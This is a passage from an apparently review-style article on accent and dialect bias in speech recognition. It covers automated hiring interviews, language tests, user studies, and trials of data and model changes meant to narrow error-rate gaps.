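HireVue, an American company, sells software that records applicants' answers to interview questions and can score them. A recogniser from another provider transcribes the answers, and a language model analyses the text. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) reports figures that HireVue published in 2022. The average WER was below 10% for English speakers in the United States and 12–22% for non-native speakers, depending on their country of origin, with the highest rate for speakers from China. HireVue argued that competing services were worse, with rates of up to 45% for Chinese speakers, and that human transcription was too slow and expensive for millions of answers. It estimated that human transcribers had a WER of 5–10%.

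Between March 2022 and March 2023, Sheard interviewed 23 people in Australia, including 18 recruiters, about AI hiring systems. Some feared that applicants could not score well if the system got their words wrong, which would make the interview a test of English. Two had asked their suppliers about accents. Both were told that the system handled them well, and one recalled the phrase "really good at understanding accents", but neither supplier gave evidence. The interviews show that employers were using these systems without knowing how well they recognised applicants' speech, but not that anyone lost a job because of an accent.

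In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the recruiters' fear was justified. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, using one human method and four automatic ones. They then trained models to score the interviews from each kind of transcript, and compared second-language English speakers with other speakers, people of colour with white people, and men with women.

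Transcription errors could bias the scores in two ways. They could push one group's scores down, which Hickman and colleagues measured as a shift in the difference between group averages:

$$\left(\bar{M}_A - \bar{M}_B\right) - \left(\bar{H}_A - \bar{H}_B\right)$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is a group's average score from the model, and $\bar{H}$ is the group's average reference score, which the model is supposed to reproduce. Suppose native speakers average 3.6 on both, while second-language speakers average 3.5 on the reference scores but 3.2 on the model's. The gap between the groups is 0.1 on the reference scores and 0.4 on the model's, a shift of 0.3 against second-language speakers.

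The errors could also make one group's scores less reliable without changing their average. A strong candidate might then score too low and a weak one too high. To detect this, Hickman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores separately for each group.

The commercial recognition services were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons, but this caused no meaningful bias in the interview scores on either measure. One likely reason is that an answer contains more words than a scoring model needs. Someone who describes calming an angry customer will probably say "customer" several times, so the model can recognise the topic even if the transcript misses one. Each model also learned from transcripts with the same kinds of errors as those in the test, so it could learn to give little weight to words the recogniser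 often got wrong. An employer who switched recognisers without retraining the scoring model might lose that protection.

This is good evidence against the assumption that a gap in WER always produces a similar gap in scores, but it doesn't show that automated interviews are fair. If the reference scores came from people who marked second-language speakers down for their accents, a model that copied those scores perfectly would pass both tests. The participants in mock interviews may also have milder accents than some real applicants. The result applies only to scoring from transcripts, not to audio language models that also process the speaker's voice.

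Human readers may react more strongly to errors than a scoring model does. In *Lost in Transcription*, a preregistered experiment with 207 people, faulty subtitles lowered ratings, though the effect did not differ clearly between groups of speakers. But ratings would presumably fall more for a group whose speech is transcribed with more errors, even if each error has the same effect for every group.

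### A complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a *Complaint of Discrimination* against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit since 2019. In 2024 she applied for a promotion, completed a HireVue video interview and was turned down. Her feedback included advice to "practice active listening". According to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025), she said the tool had failed to transcribe her speech accurately. HireVue denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025).

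The complaint's most specific evidence of a recognition error comes from D.K.'s earlier job at Intuit. According to the complaint, Intuit used software to measure how closely she followed a script when she spoke to customers, and her score was unexpectedly low. After meeting her manager, she learned that the software was missing words because of her deaf accent and reporting that she had departed from the script. Intuit allegedly moved her from phone calls to text chat with customers instead of fixing the measure.

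The evidence linking recognition errors to the lost promotion is weaker. The complaint calls HireVue's transcripts of deaf speakers "likely very inaccurate", but bases this on studies of other recognition systems. It also alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning and that some spoken questions had no subtitles. An applicant who missed a question could answer poorly even if the system transcribed the answer perfectly.

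The case also provides little evidence about regional or ethnic accents. According to the complaint, HireVue's system probably works less well for speakers of Native American English, but the research cited there on Indigenous speakers is the very small Washington State study by Wassink and colleagues. A single case can show that a kind of harm is possible, particularly if investigators obtain the transcripts and scores, but not how often it occurs or whether it falls more heavily on one group.

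### Computer-scored speaking tests

Bias is harder to define in a language test than in a job interview, because clear pronunciation is part of what the test is meant to measure. If Vietnamese speakers score lower than German speakers, the test may be biased, or the Vietnamese speakers who took it may have been less proficient. Researchers therefore compare people with the same proficiency. A question is fair in this sense if, for every possible score $s$,

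$$P(S = s \mid \theta, g) = P(S = s \mid \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the person's proficiency and $g$ is their first language. In other words, once you know how proficient someone is, their first language should tell you nothing more about their score.

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) applied this standard in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, which compared human scores with those of BERT, an early language model that processes text. Among students in grades 9 to 12 with the same proficiency, scores differed moderately by first language. The differences were larger in BERT's scores than in human ones, but the increase was very small in practice. Most of the bias therefore came from the human scoring or the questions. This kind of analysis usually estimates proficiency from the test's other questions, so it can miss a bias that affects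 every question equally.

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) showed in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* that a scoring system may be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Suppose the machine's scores for Spanish speakers are always within 0.2 points of the human scores, while its scores for Korean speakers are a full point too high half the time and a full point too low the rest. Neither group gains or loses on average, so the system passes a test of average scores. But a Korean speaker near the pass mark is much more likely to get the wrong result. They concluded, using simulated data and scores from an English proficiency test, that it may be impossible to satisfy every definition at once.

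The best-known complaint about a computer-scored language test came from Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet working in Australia and a native English speaker. The Guardian reported in August 2017 that she had scored 74 for spoken fluency on the Pearson Test of English, below the 79 that the government required for permanent residency. Kennedy, who had two university degrees taught in English, blamed the software. Pearson denied that anything was wrong with the test or its scoring, and said the immigration department had set a very high bar for applicants seeking permanent residency.

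Both accounts could be partly right. Pearson did not decide what score a migrant needed, and a fluency measure may penalise pauses and restarts in anyone's speech. But a high required score doesn't explain why a fluent native speaker fell short of it. Her Irish accent may have lowered her score, but so may nerves, a poor headset or an unusual way of answering. If trained examiners had scored the same recording without knowing the computer's result, their scores would have shown whether the computer's was unusually low. Checking whether the computer scored Irish accents too low in general would require recordings from many Irish test-takers.

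### What users report

The diary study by Mengesha and colleagues describes how people experience recognition errors. The researchers, three of whom worked at or were affiliated with Google, screened 1,865 people and chose 30 African Americans who used voice technology at least a few times a month. Over two weeks, the participants recorded videos and answered questions about what worked and what went wrong.

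When one man asked Siri to call someone, it called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. Another participant's dictated message came out with the opposite of its intended meaning and wasted a lot of the recipient's time. When errors occurred, 23 of the 30 participants felt frustrated and about half felt angry. Twenty-eight had changed the way they spoke to get better results, and 20 said having to do so bothered them.

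These percentages can't be applied to African Americans in general, because Mengesha and colleagues selected people who had experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke was the cause. Most people in such a group could be expected to have tried speaking differently. The study also has no comparison group. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that phones call the wrong person for white users too, and the diaries don't show how much more often this happens to Black users.

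The answers about race are more divided than the article's conclusions suggest. Of the 28 people who answered, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people of their race, and nine disagreed. Only six of the 30 participants said that their race came to mind when an error occurred, and another six mentioned their region. Most participants blamed the technology and only five blamed the way they had spoken, although Mengesha and colleagues write in the discussion that African Americans attribute errors to their race "rather than the system".

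For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed a larger and more varied group between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people through word of mouth, advertisements and flyers, and analysed the answers of 215 who spoke one of the dialects of interest and had nearly completed the survey. Most participants in Atlanta were Black, and most in Tucson were Native American. The Gulf Coast group included Black and French Creole speakers, and the Miami Beach group included Hispanic and Black people of Caribbean background. The table shows the share who chose each answer, and people could choose more than one.

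| | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 61 | 43 | 25 |
| Cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | 44% | 52% | 63% | 72% |
| Assistant took words out of context | 37% | 48% | 70% | 76% |
| Repeated themselves | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Imitated the assistant's voice | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% |
| Stopped using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

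Differences between the sites may not reflect differences between dialects. The Miami Beach participants were students and staff at one university, while some of the Atlanta participants came from a conference of Black engineers. In Tucson, the 80% who stopped using the technology were 20 of only 25 participants.

The meaning of "stopped using" is also unclear. Liang and Wassink interpret it as abandoning speech recognition completely, but every participant reported using voice technology regularly. The question asked what people did when a system failed, so many may have meant that they gave up on that attempt or on one device. The survey would have missed people who had given up on voice technology altogether, and they may have had the worst experiences.

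In the open-ended answers, many participants blamed themselves when the technology failed, even though they understood that developers had not designed it for people who spoke as they did. A Native American woman in Tucson said her first thought was always what she was doing wrong. An Atlanta participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A person from the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri when the request was urgent. Another participant spoke as if to a foreigner, which worked but felt awkward.

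Liang and Wassink argue that accuracy tests miss this burden, and their evidence on this point is convincing. WER measures how accurately the system transcribed the words, but not whether the speaker first had to repeat them three times in an unnatural voice. Accounts from people who volunteer for a study about failing technology can't show how common such experiences are, but they can show what kinds of harm exist and what researchers should measure. A survey of a random sample that included speakers of the standard variety could then show how unequal the burden is.

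### How adapted speech can hide the gap

If people change how they speak to a device, its recordings no longer represent how they speak elsewhere. A company that measures accuracy on those recordings could then underestimate the gap. Write $s$ for the share of a group's requests that its members make in adapted speech. The error rate in the company's recordings is

$$E_{\text{recorded}} = s\,E_{\text{adapted}} + (1 - s)\,E_{\text{natural}}.$$

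In an invented example, a system has a WER of 5% for speakers of the standard variety. For speakers of a dialect, the WER is 20% when they speak naturally and 8% when they adapt their speech. If they adapt 80% of the time, the WER on the recordings is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 20%, or 10.4%. The company measures a gap of about 5 points, while the gap for natural speech is 15. If the people with the highest error rates stop using the device, the recorded gap shrinks further, although the system hasn't improved for anyone.

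The same recordings may become training data. Suppose dialect speakers are 10% of users and make as many requests as everyone else. If they adapt their speech in 80% of their requests, only 2% of all recordings contain natural dialect speech. If half of the dialect speakers give up, the share falls to about 1%. A model trained on these recordings would have few examples of natural dialect speech, so users would have to keep adapting. Neither user study tested whether this happens at any company, and the effect would depend on how much a company relies on recordings from its own users.

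The effect also depends on whether adapting works. Some participants in both studies said it did, but the study of British accents described earlier found that speaking slowly did not consistently help speakers of marginalised varieties. People may also adapt in ways that have little to do with dialect. Mengesha and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lengthened their vowels after Siri misunderstood them, which isn't a feature of any particular regional dialect. If a speaker exaggerates every word but keeps the same accent, the errors may continue and still appear in the company's recordings.

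Repeated requests may be a more reliable sign of failure. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 178 of the 215 participants repeated themselves when a system failed. A company could count how often users make the same request twice in a row and check whether this happens more in some places than in others. That count would miss people who switch to typing after the first failure. At the three sites that offered the option, 69% of participants said they did this when they completed a task by hand. A more direct test would be to ask people to say the same thing as they would to a friend and then as they would to a device, and compare the error rates.

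Recordings made for research can capture natural speech that ordinary use leaves out, and many affected speakers are willing to help. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of respondents said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition, and 6.6% refused. An Atlanta participant who felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by the technology's failures was willing to take part but expected to be paid.

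## Trials of better training data

The most common proposal for closing accuracy gaps is to train speech recognition systems on more speech from the people whose speech they recognise poorly. Developers can look for this speech in recordings they already hold, pay people to record it, or generate it with a speech synthesiser. In most trials, errors fell for the intended group. The apparent size of the benefit depends heavily on which measure researchers report and who is in the test set.

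### Finding African American English in voice searches

Companies with popular voice products hold millions of recordings that aren't labeled by dialect. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (2023), Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google trained a classifier to pick out recordings likely to be in African American English (AAE).

The researchers started with a speech model already trained on multilingual YouTube audio and added a small network that gives each recording an AAE score between 0 and 1. They trained this classifier on about 43 hours of AAE from CORAAL interviews and YouTube videos, with mainstream American speech for contrast. They then gathered voice searches from parts of the South where AAE is common and from the 70 largest US metropolitan areas, and kept the roughly 8.5 million that scored at least 0.7. A large recogniser transcribed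 these searches, and the researchers used the transcripts to fine-tune a smaller one.

After fine-tuning, the word error rate (WER) on AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, a relative improvement of 7.7%, while the rate on mainstream speech stayed at 5.2%. The relative gap between the two fell from 25% to about 15%, which Garg and colleagues report as a 38.9% reduction in disparity (38.5% in their abstract). The improvement and the narrower gap both reflect the same half-point drop, or about one fewer wrong word in every 200 for an AAE speaker, which is hard to notice in searches a few words long.

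To test whether the model had improved on AAE pronunciation, the team compared error rates on two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both test sets. Errors on AAE fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, and errors on mainstream speech rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. The relative gap fell from 75% to 38.5%, but it would have fallen only to 50% if the mainstream rate had stayed at 1.2%. Nearly a third of the reduction therefore came from slightly worse results for mainstream speakers, though this estimate is rough because the error rates are rounded.

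Further versions of the experiment show the cost to other speakers more clearly. The table gives results on the Southern test set.

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Number | WER, AAE | WER, mainstream | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| South and big cities | 8.5 million | 6.0% | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| Big cities only | 5.5 million | 6.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% |
| South only | 3 million | 6.1% | 5.5% | 10.9% |

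Garg and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity. Their results give this some support, since 3 million Southern recordings reduced AAE errors more than 5.5 million from big cities did. But the Southern recordings produced the narrowest gap partly by raising the error rate for mainstream speech from 5.2% to 5.5%. The combined recordings gave both groups lower error rates than the Southern recordings alone, so a developer who looked only at the relative gap would choose the version that is worse for both.

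The gains were smaller on a second test set, from the big cities, where WER fell from 6.6% to 6.4% for AAE and rose from 4.3% to 4.4% for mainstream speech. The classifier also chose the test recordings, so the results cover only the AAE it can recognise. It found 94.7% of the AAE in 100 hand-checked searches, but only 37.1% in another 200. Many AAE speakers may therefore be missing from the test, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge they still need to try the model on recordings the classifier didn't select.

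### Finding badly served speakers without labels

A dialect classifier can identify only the dialects its developers thought to include. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon looked for users whom a voice assistant served badly, without deciding in advance who they were. The team converted the sound of each user saying the assistant's wake word into a list of numbers describing the voice. An algorithm then sorted the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices.

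Dheram and colleagues ranked the clusters by the recogniser's confidence, its estimate of the probability that a transcript is right, so they needed no human transcripts at this stage. They treated the lowest-ranked 10% of clusters as the badly served group. When they checked this group against human transcripts, its WER was 65% higher than everyone else's.

They also tried a cruder method that used ZIP codes where a single census category, which they don't name, made up at least 75% of the population. The group they found this way had a WER 42% higher than everyone else's but included only 0.8% of speakers. The two methods used different datasets, so the comparison is approximate.

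The voice clusters may have little to do with accent. Dheram and colleagues did not analyse who was in them, and a cluster could consist of children or people with hoarse voices. That may not matter to a company that wants to reduce errors, but the method can't show how well the assistant works for any particular dialect.

The team tested the remedy only on the ZIP-code group. They raised its share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, using a stronger model to write the transcripts. The group's word error rate fell by 5% in relative terms and everyone else's rose by 1.6%, which narrowed the relative gap from 56.3% to 46.2%.

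Dheram and colleagues regard the 1.6% increase in errors for the larger group as insignificant, and it may be chance. But that group is more than a hundred times as large as the other. If the increase is real and everyone speaks to the assistant equally often, the system would make about 25 extra errors for every error it avoided. A company might still accept that to help people with much higher error rates, but there would be far fewer extra errors per error avoided if the group being helped made up 10% of users.

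Giving the model each speaker's group narrowed the gap further, to 38.5%. Combining this with the extra recordings brought no additional benefit, probably because a ZIP code is a poor guide to how someone speaks. A classifier trained to recognise the group by sound assigned only 40% of the extra recordings to that group. Neither Amazon nor Google appears to have published a follow-up showing whether these gains reached their products.

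### Project Elevate Black Voices

Google's classifier could find African American English (AAE) only if people used it when they spoke to Google. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, reported that Google's recordings rarely contain natural AAE because many Black users adapt their speech. Her team at Google worked with Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, to collect natural AAE directly.

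Howard's researchers held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed technology and culture, and people could ask what would happen to their data. According to Howard University, the team ended each event by inviting the audience to sign up for three weeks of recording. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that more than 530 people in 32 states took part and received up to $599 each for answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?" They recorded 600 hours of speech, which a Black-owned company transcribed.

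Howard released the dataset in June 2025. The university owns it and decides who gets a licence. Google, which funded the project, may use the recordings to improve its products, and researchers at other historically Black colleges and universities can apply for access. WTOP's *Speech recognition programs don't get everything right, especially if you're Black* (2025) reported that there was no date for offering the dataset to other companies. *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users*, in Howard's student newspaper The Hilltop, reported that Google was so far the only company using the data and that Howard was discussing terms with others.

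Neither Howard nor Google appears to have published error rates from before and after training on these recordings, so the benefit to users is unknown more than a year after the release. In October 2026, Hill (2026) still described the work as under way in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*. A convincing test would train the same recogniser with and without the 600 hours and compare the two versions on AAE speakers from another source. The training would also need to be repeated several times, because Ginjala and colleagues found that the random seed alone could change the WER for Black speakers by almost five points.

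### Whether gains carry over

The closest substitute for that test uses older recordings. In *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, Coats (2026) fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on 344 hours of interviews that fieldworkers recorded with people across the American South between 1969 and 1983. The table shows the results for the largest model, Whisper-large-v3.

| Test recordings | WER before | WER after |
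|---|---|---|
| Southern interviews from the same collection | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| AAE interviews from CORAAL | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Southern speakers reading aloud, from Common Voice | 5.1% | 6.5% |

The improvement on the Southern interviews is probably larger than it would be for new speakers. Coats split the collection into training and test sets by short segment rather than by speaker, so the model could be trained on one part of an interview and tested on another. The CORAAL result doesn't have this problem, because its speakers come from a different project.

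Southern English and AAE share some pronunciations, such as the flattened vowel in "like", which may explain why training the model on Southern English improved its score on AAE. But the fine-tuned model also learned to transcribe "um" and repeated words, which Whisper usually leaves out. If the CORAAL reference transcripts include these, the model's score would improve even if it recognised speech no better. Coats does not separate the two effects, and Heuser and colleagues found that such differences in transcription style affect the score more than dialect grammar does.

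Errors on speech read aloud rose by more than a quarter, with increases for five of the six model sizes, even though these speakers are also from the South. A model adapted to old, conversational recordings may do worse on clean, careful speech in a similar accent.

*PAREDA* (2026), which presents a collection of research discussions by speakers with various accents, reports a similar mismatch. Fine-tuning Whisper-medium on GLOBE, a collection of accented English read aloud, raised its WER from 13.5% to 15.8%. Fine-tuning it on PAREDA as well lowered the rate to 4.5%. A drop this large probably reflects technical vocabulary and conversational style as well as accent. The smaller models usually did better when trained on all the accents than on just one. The smallest Whisper had a WER of 12.6% on Indian speakers after training on Indian recordings alone, and 11.9% after training on every accent.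 This may simply be because the full collection contains more speech.

### How much speech a system needs

Sun and colleagues cut errors sharply on Scottish English with a few hundred recordings, but their model already recognised that variety fairly well. Varieties that differ more from a model's training data need more recordings. In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper-large had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, a creole related to English. The smaller Whisper-medium had an error rate of 40% after fine-tuning on 20 hours of Patois and 30% after fine-tuning on 40 hours.

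From results like these, Madden and colleagues derived a formula, which *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls in Caribbean accents, restates as

$$\text{WER} = 158.06 \times M^{-0.255} \times D^{-0.269}.$$

$M$ is the number of parameters in the model, $D$ is the number of hours of training speech, and the formula gives the WER as a fraction, so 0.30 means 30%. *TRIDENT* cites the formula as evidence that more data helps more than a bigger model. But the two exponents are almost the same, so doubling the data lowers the WER by 17% and doubling the size of the model lowers it by 16%.

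The formula implies that halving the WER takes about 13 times as much speech, so going from 30% to 15% would require more than 500 hours. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used 20 to 40 hours, and results from a project designed to transcribe music may not apply to conversation.

Trials on African languages confirm that the first hours of training speech help most, but the amount a system needs varies. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) describes fine-tuning on increasing amounts of speech in 13 languages. The WER of Meta's MMS on Bambara, a language of Mali, fell from 72.2% with one hour of training speech to 19.0% with 20 hours. Whisper's WER on Bemba, a language of Zambia, started at a similar level but was still 37.3% with 100 hours. Whisper's original training already included Kinyarwanda, but its WER on that language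 was still 32.4% after 200 more hours.

*WAXAL* (2026) presents a collection of African speech and a trial of three models in 19 languages. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test recordings. Fine-tuning reduced errors in all 57 combinations of model and language, but some of the fine-tuned systems are still of little use. MMS could not transcribe Dagbani or Ikposo at all before fine-tuning, and afterwards its word error rate was 47.5% for Dagbani and 75.7% for Ikposo.

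A large dataset can still contain little speech for most of the varieties it covers. The transcribed data for *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a recogniser for Indian languages, totals 30,565 hours across 65 languages and dialects. Thirteen of these account for 76% of the hours, while 41 have less than 100 hours each. The developers combined existing public collections, so the imbalance reflects what earlier projects recorded.

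### Synthetic accented speech

Synthesising speech in missing accents could be much cheaper than recording it. Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) tried this for Indian and Korean English in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*. They split recordings of standard American speech into individual sounds, which a large language model rewrote to imitate the accent, for instance by changing the "w" in "will" to a "v". A synthesiser then pronounced the result in the voice of a real Indian or Korean speaker, which it had learned from ten recordings lasting about 36 seconds in total.

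The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on 500 of these synthetic recordings and tested it on real speech from three people per accent. The table shows the average result across the three speakers for each accent.

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | WER, Indian English | WER, Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Synthetic, imitating the voice only | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| Synthetic, with rewritten sounds as well | 16.9% | 15.8% |
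| Real | 11.4% | 12.7% |

Synthetic speech gave 60–70% of the improvement that real speech gave. Little of this came from imitating the accent's sounds correctly. When Halychanskyi and colleagues replaced sounds at random, the recogniser improved almost as much for Indian English and only modestly less for Korean English, even though the random Korean recordings were so garbled that Whisper got 93% of the words wrong. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more tolerant of unexpected pronunciations.

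Synthetic recordings helped only when there were few real ones. With three real recordings of Indian English, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered the WER from 19.5% to 16.8%. With more than about eight, the model did better without the synthetic speech, perhaps because the synthetic recordings far outnumbered the real ones. For Korean English, the threshold was about 25. A different mixture might have worked better, since the researchers always added the same 500 synthetic recordings. Still, the results favor recording a real speaker if a developer can find one willing to read a few dozen sentences.

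The trial covered six speakers reading aloud, and its recogniser had no language model. The method also starts from standard American sentences, so it can produce a new pronunciation of "he is a pastor" but not "he a pastor". Someone would have to write sentences in AAE before the method could teach a system AAE grammar.

Larger trials have used synthetic speech to supply more sentences rather than a new accent. *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) tested this on conversations that switch between Mandarin and English. On one test set, a model trained on 100 hours of synthetic speech had an error rate of 19.0%, compared with 13.4% for a model trained on 100 hours of real speech. Matching the real speech took 200 hours of synthetic speech. The next three blocks of 100 hours cut errors by about 10%, 4% and 2.5%. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of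 Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that adding synthetic speech to real recordings lowered the word error rate by 15% for Hindi, 13% for Telugu and 9% for Kannada, slightly less than adding more real speech did.

### How to write down dialect forms

More recordings won't teach a system to transcribe a dialect accurately if the transcripts standardise it. In Google's 2023 trial, a recogniser transcribed the training data, so if it standardised grammar, the fine-tuned model could have learned to do the same. A lower word error rate might not have revealed this, because few of the errors involve grammar.

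Human transcribers also disagree about what they hear. Amazon had three people transcribe each recording independently. All three transcripts differed from each other for 26% of the recordings from the badly served ZIP codes, compared with 17% of the others. Dheram and colleagues suggest that the transcribers were less familiar with that kind of speech, though poorer audio would have the same effect.

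Training on exact transcripts appears to change what a model writes. One speaker in the Southern interviews said that cotton and corn were all he "growed". Whisper wrote "grew", and the version Coats had fine-tuned on careful transcripts wrote "growed". This is a single example, and nobody has counted how often the change occurs, but it shows that a model's tendency to standardise dialect can be changed.

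Some users would prefer the standard version, for instance when dictating a job application. That is a reason to standardise the output on request, but not the training data. Software can delete "um" from an exact transcript or rewrite its grammar, but it can't restore a habitual "be" missing from the transcript.

An accurate transcript records what the person said, not what a speaker of the dialect might be expected to say. Lucretia Williams, who leads the Howard project, told Washingtonian that published quotations from interviews with her sometimes drop the "-ed" from a word, which she blames on transcription software. For Project Elevate Black Voices, Howard's specialists in AAE worked with the transcribers, and Heldreth describes plans for written guides to the features of Black speech.

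### Consent, payment and ownership

The Google and Amazon trials used recordings from customers. Both companies had removed identifying details, but neither paper discusses whether the customers had agreed to let a company sort their speech by dialect or neighbourhood. Anyone with a classifier that detects African American English could also use it on recorded phone calls to pick out people who are probably Black.

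Recognition errors in surveillance and policing can put speakers of African American English in danger, according to *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a review of 44 papers. More accurate recognition would reduce that danger but also make it easier to monitor what these speakers say. The review therefore argues that technical fixes aren't enough, and that the communities concerned should have a say in how developers collect and use speech.

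Because Howard owns its dataset, it can turn a company away, set conditions or charge for a licence, and it keeps the recordings on its own servers. The university also paid the speakers because, as Williams told Washingtonian, researchers often gain more from such projects than participants do. Fair payment limits how much speech a project can afford to collect. If everyone received the full $599, paying the speakers cost about $530 per hour of audio, before any transcription.

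Howard University owns the recordings, but ending Google's licence would not by itself remove what a model had already learned from them. The owner is also the university rather than the people it recorded, and its announcement mentions no vote or share of licence fees for them. Chase Howard, a student quoted in The Hilltop, wanted to know what students would gain from the project, such as internships that would let them help build the technology.

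Restricting access also makes the dataset less useful for research. Coats published both the Southern recordings and the fine-tuned model, so anyone can check the results. But the people in those recordings gave their interviews more than 40 years ago and could not have foreseen that their voices would be used to train AI. Howard could allow outside checks without giving up control. It could keep some recordings out of all training and run other companies' systems on them itself, much as Hugging Face does with its private test sets.

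## Trials of changed models and training methods

Developers can change how a model learns from the recordings they already have. Some designs include the speaker's dialect as an input, while others train the model to ignore accent, and researchers have reported fewer errors with both. Developers can also focus training on whichever group has the worst results, or adapt an existing model to each speaker during use.

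### Telling the model the dialect

One simple method is to put a tag such as "Egyptian" at the start of every training transcript. The model learns to output the tag before the words, so it first predicts the dialect and then uses that prediction to transcribe the speech. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) presents a model of this kind for Arabic. It was trained on 39,000 hours of machine-transcribed web audio from five countries and on a collection of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in schools and news broadcasts. The table compares its word error rate (WER) with that of separate models for each dialect and of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the best outside system in the test.

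| | Algerian | Iraqi | Saudi | Syrian | Egyptian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 47.1% | 28.5% | 16.6% | 13.8% | 37.1% | 28.6% |
| One model, guessed tag | 36.8% | 28.9% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 32.8% | 25.5% |
| Same model, correct tag | 35.3% | 27.8% | 12.6% | 13.2% | 29.2% | 23.6% |
| Separate models | 33.6% | 30.0% | 12.1% | 14.3% | 29.3% | 23.9% |

With guessed tags, the gap between the best-served dialect and Algerian, the worst-served, was 24 points, compared with 33 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The tags may account for little of the improvement, since the experiment included no version of the model without them and the training data alone could explain it.

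The model correctly identified 99% of Standard Arabic recordings but only 58% to 74% of dialect recordings, depending on the dialect. When it misclassified dialect speech, it labelled it as Standard Arabic nearly three quarters of the time. It did especially poorly on short recordings, identifying only 8% of Saudi clips under three seconds and labelling 69% of them as Standard Arabic. This would be a problem for a voice assistant that mostly receives short commands.

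A wrong tag did not always matter. Correct tags lowered WER by 3.6 points for Egyptian but by only 0.2 for Saudi, the dialect the model identified least often. On eight test sets from other collections, the average WER was slightly worse with correct tags (32.6%) than with the model's own guesses (32.0%). Some of these sets are tiny, but the tags may also be part of the reason. They name a country, and an Egyptian speaking formally might get a better transcript under the "wrong" tag.

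Kumar, Amartyaveer and Ghosh (2026), in *Jointly Improving Dialect Identification and ASR in Indian Languages*, measured the cost of a wrong tag more directly. They compared an ordinary recogniser with one that writes a tag first, using read speech in 33 dialects of eight Indian languages. Where the tag was right, WER was 17.4%, compared with 17.9% for the ordinary recogniser on the same recordings. Where it was wrong, WER was 21.9%, compared with 20.7%. A right tag therefore saved about 0.5 points and a wrong one cost about 1.1. If $p$ is the share of correct guesses, tagging breaks even when

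$$0.50\,p = 1.11\,(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is about 69%. The system guessed correctly 81% of the time, so it came out slightly ahead on average. If the costs are similar for every dialect, speakers of one that the system recognises only half the time would be better off without tags.

Those speakers may already have the worst transcripts. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that, across 16 Chinese dialect categories, systems tended to get more characters wrong in the dialects they identified less accurately (a correlation of −0.76). Hakka and Southern Min were hard both to identify and to transcribe. Misidentification need not cause the errors, since a shortage of training speech would lead to both problems.

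Kumar and colleagues built a model that replaces the single dialect tag with a learned vector, a list of numbers that can represent uncertainty about the dialect. Its WER was 20.7% on the recordings that the tagging system had mislabelled, the same as the ordinary recogniser's, and 17.1% on the others. The model seems to keep the benefit of knowing the dialect without the penalty for mislabelling it, although it is about a quarter larger than the ordinary recogniser. The error rate fell from 25.1% to 24.4% for Kannada, the language with the highest rate, and from 11.4% to 10.9% for Chhattisgarhi, the language with the lowest.

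Speakers who mix varieties are harder to tag because the model has to choose one tag before it writes the first word. A presenter might open in formal Arabic and then chat with a guest in Egyptian, and many speakers of African American English (AAE) use its features in only some sentences. A vector that changes during the recording could follow such shifts, but none of these trials tested that.

### Separate modules for each accent

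A developer can go further and give each accent its own part of the model. Copying the whole model for every accent would be expensive, so researchers usually freeze it and train small additions. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique, the module for accent $j$ adds a correction to a matrix of the model's weights $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + B_j A_j$$

$B_j$ is tall and narrow and $A_j$ is short and wide, so together they contain few numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-16 module has 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

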